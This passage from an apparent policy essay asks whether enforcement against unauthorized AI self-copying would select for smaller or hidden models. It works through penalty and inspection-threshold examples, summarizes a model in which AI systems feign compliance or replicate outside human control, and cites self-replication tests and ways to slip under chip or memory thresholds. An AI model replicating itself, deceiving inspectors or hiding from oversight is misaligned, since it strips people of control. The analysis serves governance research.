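If copies can't sustain their own numbers, how many remain also depends on how many people release. Cadotte shows that unauthorized copies can keep increasing even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing authorized population keeps producing new ones. The same reasoning applies to the mix of sizes. Suppose people release 100 small copies and 100 large ones every month. Counting both survivors and successors, every 100 small copies leave 50 the next month, and every 100 large ones leave 20. The numbers settle at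 200 small copies and 125 large ones. But if people release 300 large copies a month, large copies settle at 375 and outnumber the small ones, even though inspectors remove them faster.

### What the penalty applies to

The numbers in this example are invented. A large copy uses 16 chips and earns $48 a day, and a small copy uses one chip and earns $2. Each chip costs $1 a day. The table shows the daily profit from each copy under different rules.

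| Rule | Large copy | Small copy |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | $32 | $1 |
| Penalty of $1.50 per chip | $8 | −$0.50 |
| Penalty of $5 per copy | $27 | −$4 |
| Inspections only at sites with more than 8 chips, with an expected loss of $40 | −$8 | $1 |

Only the last rule favors the small copy. The expected loss of $40 could be a 10 percent chance each day of losing $400.

Both penalties favor the large copy over the small one, as prohibition favors whiskey over beer. The penalty per copy, like the shipping charge on coffee, is the same for both, so it takes a smaller share of the large copy's greater value. The penalty per chip also takes a smaller share, because the large copy earns $3 per chip and the small one earns only $2.

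More generally, enforcement favors whatever earns the most per unit of the thing inspectors penalize. For drugs that is often weight, but for AI it could be chips, copies, electricity or network traffic, and penalizing each one might favor a different system.

The result also depends on what the copies earn. If the small copy earned $4 a day, its profit without enforcement would be $3. A penalty of $2.50 per chip would leave it with $0.50, while the large copy would lose $8. As small models improve, a penalty on chips could start to favor them.

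Nobody knows what real copies could earn, but their costs are easier to estimate. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, running Kimi K2.5 on thirteen H100s costs roughly 26 to 33 times as much as running Qwen3.6-27B on one A100. Someone running unauthorized copies for profit would choose the smaller model even without a limit, unless they expected a copy of Kimi to earn at least that many times as much as a copy of Qwen.

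Regulators are likely to use a threshold because they can't inspect every computer. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the usual approach to AI governance as focused on powerful models that run on large, trackable clusters, and lists small models and hidden models among the challenges to this approach. So the best reason to take the argument seriously is that a threshold, the rule that favors small copies in the example, is also the rule most like existing policy ideas.

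A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets such a threshold. It covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. The large copy in the example would not be covered if it ran on exactly 16 H100s. Kimi K2.5 would exceed the memory limit at two bytes per parameter but not at one.

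An operator could therefore get under the threshold by compressing a trillion-parameter model instead of switching to a small one. The treaty is mainly concerned with training new models, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But it shows that a threshold favors systems just below it, which can still be very large.

### Harsher penalties and evasion

The iron law also concerns the intensity of enforcement, and a published model suggests that harsher penalties on AI replication could backfire. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models four types of AI system that compete to replicate. Self-directed systems put all their resources into replication. Compliant systems devote a share c to helping people, display systems devote a share cD to looking compliant, and escape systems devote a share cE to replicating outside human control.

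Inspectors reduce the replication of any system they judge to be self-directed by a fraction π, and they misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the four types grow at these rates:

- Self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- Compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- Display: 1 − cD
- Escape: 1 − cE

Lo and Zhao work through a case in which c is 0.10, ε is 0.10, cD is 0.15 and cE is 0.20.

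| Penalty (π) | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, systems that ignore the rules grow faster. Above it, compliant systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that systems that only appear to comply grow faster.

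This is close to the iron law, but the model doesn't cover size. In this case, harsh penalties also favor systems that deceive inspectors over systems that hide from them, and a system that passes inspection doesn't need to be small.

Size could matter if it affects how much growth a system loses by escaping control. Suppose a small system loses 0.12 instead of 0.20 but is otherwise the same. With a penalty of 0.3, it would grow at 0.880 and overtake the compliant type, which grows at 0.873. This extension is hypothetical and isn't in Lo and Zhao's paper, but it shows how easier hiding would narrow the range of penalties that work.

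Better inspection would widen that range. With the original costs, halving the error rate to 5 percent would keep compliant systems ahead even if inspectors stopped every system they judged self-directed from replicating at all. In this model, severe penalties are dangerous only when combined with poor detection.

### What favors large systems

Large models have an advantage if copying takes skill, but test results differ on how big it is. Pan and colleagues found that larger models generally copied themselves more reliably. In the tests by Air and colleagues, which used easy targets, a model's generation mattered more than its size. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target server in 58 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 64 percent for Qwen3.5-122B. Of the two 35-billion-parameter models, the older one succeeded in 36 percent and the newer one in 81 percent.

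The benefits of size may also be shrinking. An MIT Sloan article by Murray describes MIT FutureTech research suggesting that each increase in computing power improves performance less than the last. Systems built or run with limited resources could soon perform about as well as leading larger ones, and Murray warns that this would make oversight harder.

Controls on chips, like controls on drug precursors, would limit the total supply, however well people hide their copies. An operator short of chips wants to get the most from each one, which in the invented example means running the large copy. Chinese developers under export controls likewise cut computation more than file size. But chip controls would do little about gaming cards that people already own.

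Controls on weights look weaker, because good weights are already public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1 had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Keeping the leading models' weights private therefore sets would-be copiers back only a few months, at least compared with models the public can use.

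Open weights also help people who want large systems. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. If governments stopped developers from releasing new weights, unauthorized copies would fall further behind, but only gradually.

*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 GB of memory, though slowly. An operator would still have to store all the weights, and slow copies would earn less and take longer to spread. But if inspectors count chips or memory, a patient operator could hide a slow large model instead of a fast small one.

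### Capable models are shrinking without a ban

Developers are already fitting more ability into smaller models for ordinary commercial reasons. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared open models released since 2023 on five benchmarks and found that the highest ability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, matching a given score a year later takes about one-twelfth as many parameters.

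Tests on ordinary hardware show the same trend. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in December 2024. GPT-4, which has 1.8 trillion parameters according to Epoch AI, scored 31 percent in June 2023. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be somewhat longer.

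*The LLM Time Machine*, one person's set of benchmarks, compares models on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The best model in September 2024 had 72 billion parameters and scored 71 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The best model in April 2026 had 27 billion parameters, scored 86, and ran 2.7 times as fast.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) also looks at 128 GB laptops but picks a different best model. It reports that the best model such a laptop could run scored 10 on an Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 two years later. The first was Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, and the second was a heavily compressed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion. People with a fixed amount of memory evidently don't always want the fewest parameters, and may choose the largest model that fits.

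*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models, because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces.

None of this required a ban on large models. Tsinghua University, where some of the densing law researchers work, links the research to models for edge devices, which run AI locally instead of in a data center. Companies also save money when a smaller model can do the same job.

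This trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of enforcement. Suppose a limit on self-copying takes effect in January, and by the next January the typical unauthorized copy has fallen from 120 billion parameters to 10 billion. If operators wanted the same ability as before, the trend that Xiao and colleagues found would explain the whole drop. Citing the drop as evidence for the iron law would have the same weakness as Thornton's comparison of drug budgets with marijuana potency.

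Legal users, however, may use the gains for more capable models instead of smaller ones, as DeepSeek did. If legal models stayed the same size while unauthorized copies shrank, enforcement could be part of the reason. A fair test therefore has to compare unauthorized copies with the models people legally run at the same time.

### Would a small hidden system be more dangerous?

A more compact drug usually has a stronger effect per gram, so the iron law predicts more harm to users. A smaller AI model may have more ability per gigabyte, but its danger depends on its total ability. At any given time, the best small models are usually less capable than the best large ones.

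Knowledge is especially hard to compress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure researchers and institutions. Among 93 open-weight models, scores rose steadily with the number of parameters, but newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size. The improvement was about a tenth of what the densing law predicts and small enough to be due to chance.

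A model can learn to apply the rules of reasoning more efficiently, but a fact such as a founding date takes up space. Li cites estimates that a model stores two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits, a model with 27 billion parameters could hold about 7 GB of facts, and one with a trillion could hold about 250 GB.

A small system would therefore do worse at tasks that need a lot of specialized knowledge. It could look facts up online, but that takes time and leaves traces.

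Spreading seems to depend more on the skills that models mostly keep when compressed. Pan and colleagues found that success at self-copying was most closely related to reasoning, language and following instructions. If that holds outside the laboratory, a model could lose much of its knowledge as it shrinks and still copy itself well. Enforcement that favored small systems might then leave copies that spread well but are less useful for complicated tasks.

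Running more copies could make up for some of that weakness. In the example, the chips for one large copy could run 16 small ones. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of agents can do damage, but the incident doesn't show that many weak models can match a few strong ones.

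An agent program that relies on a remote model has an even smaller footprint and can be very capable, but the company that runs the model can cut off its access.

The danger also depends on when someone runs a small system. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a gaming card in late 2027 could run something comparable to the best models of late 2026. A hidden system on that card would be much more capable than today's small models, although defenders would presumably have better models by then too. The lag may make such a system manageable if organizations use the newer models to protect their computers, but many are slow to fix even known weaknesses.

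A small hidden system is therefore probably less dangerous than a large hidden one, but it could be more dangerous than a large system that inspectors find within a day. If a limit mostly replaced large, detectable copies with small, hidden ones, the risk might go up or down. If it also reduced the total number of copies, it could be worthwhile even if the remaining ones were harder to detect. American Prohibition cut total drinking while raising the share of spirits, and a limit on copying could have similarly mixed results.

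### Observations that would settle the question

The clearest sign that limits favor small systems would be a cluster of sites just below an inspection threshold. Suppose inspectors check only sites with more than eight chips, and the number of unauthorized copies running on seven or eight chips jumps soon after inspections begin. The rule is the likely cause, because general improvement in small models would give operators no reason to stop at eight.

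Researchers could also compare countries that begin enforcement at different times, as Sevigny and colleagues did with medical marijuana laws. If the iron law holds, unauthorized copies should shrink faster than legal models where enforcement begins, and the gap should narrow if enforcement ends. The comparison should cover systems that do similar work, since a spam operation and a hacking group might want different models regardless of enforcement.

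Like drug seizures, the copies that inspectors catch would be a poor sample of all copies, because large ones are probably easier to find. Security researchers could help correct for this by setting up vulnerable machines as decoys and recording which models end up on them. The decoys would need different amounts of hardware, because a copy that needs seven graphics cards can't run on a machine with one.

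Testing for natural selection would require a contained experiment. Researchers could place copies of several sizes on two sealed networks and remove some at regular intervals, choosing them at random on the first network and removing those with the largest footprints on the second. If small copies became more common at the same rate on both, faster copying or easier hosting would explain the change. If they increased more on the second network and their descendants stayed small, enforcement would be selecting for small size.

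It would count against the argument if unauthorized copies turned out to be as large as the models that legal users run for the same work, or if they ran mostly in big data centers under false names. Either result would suggest that operators had found it easier to hide among legal users than to use smaller systems.
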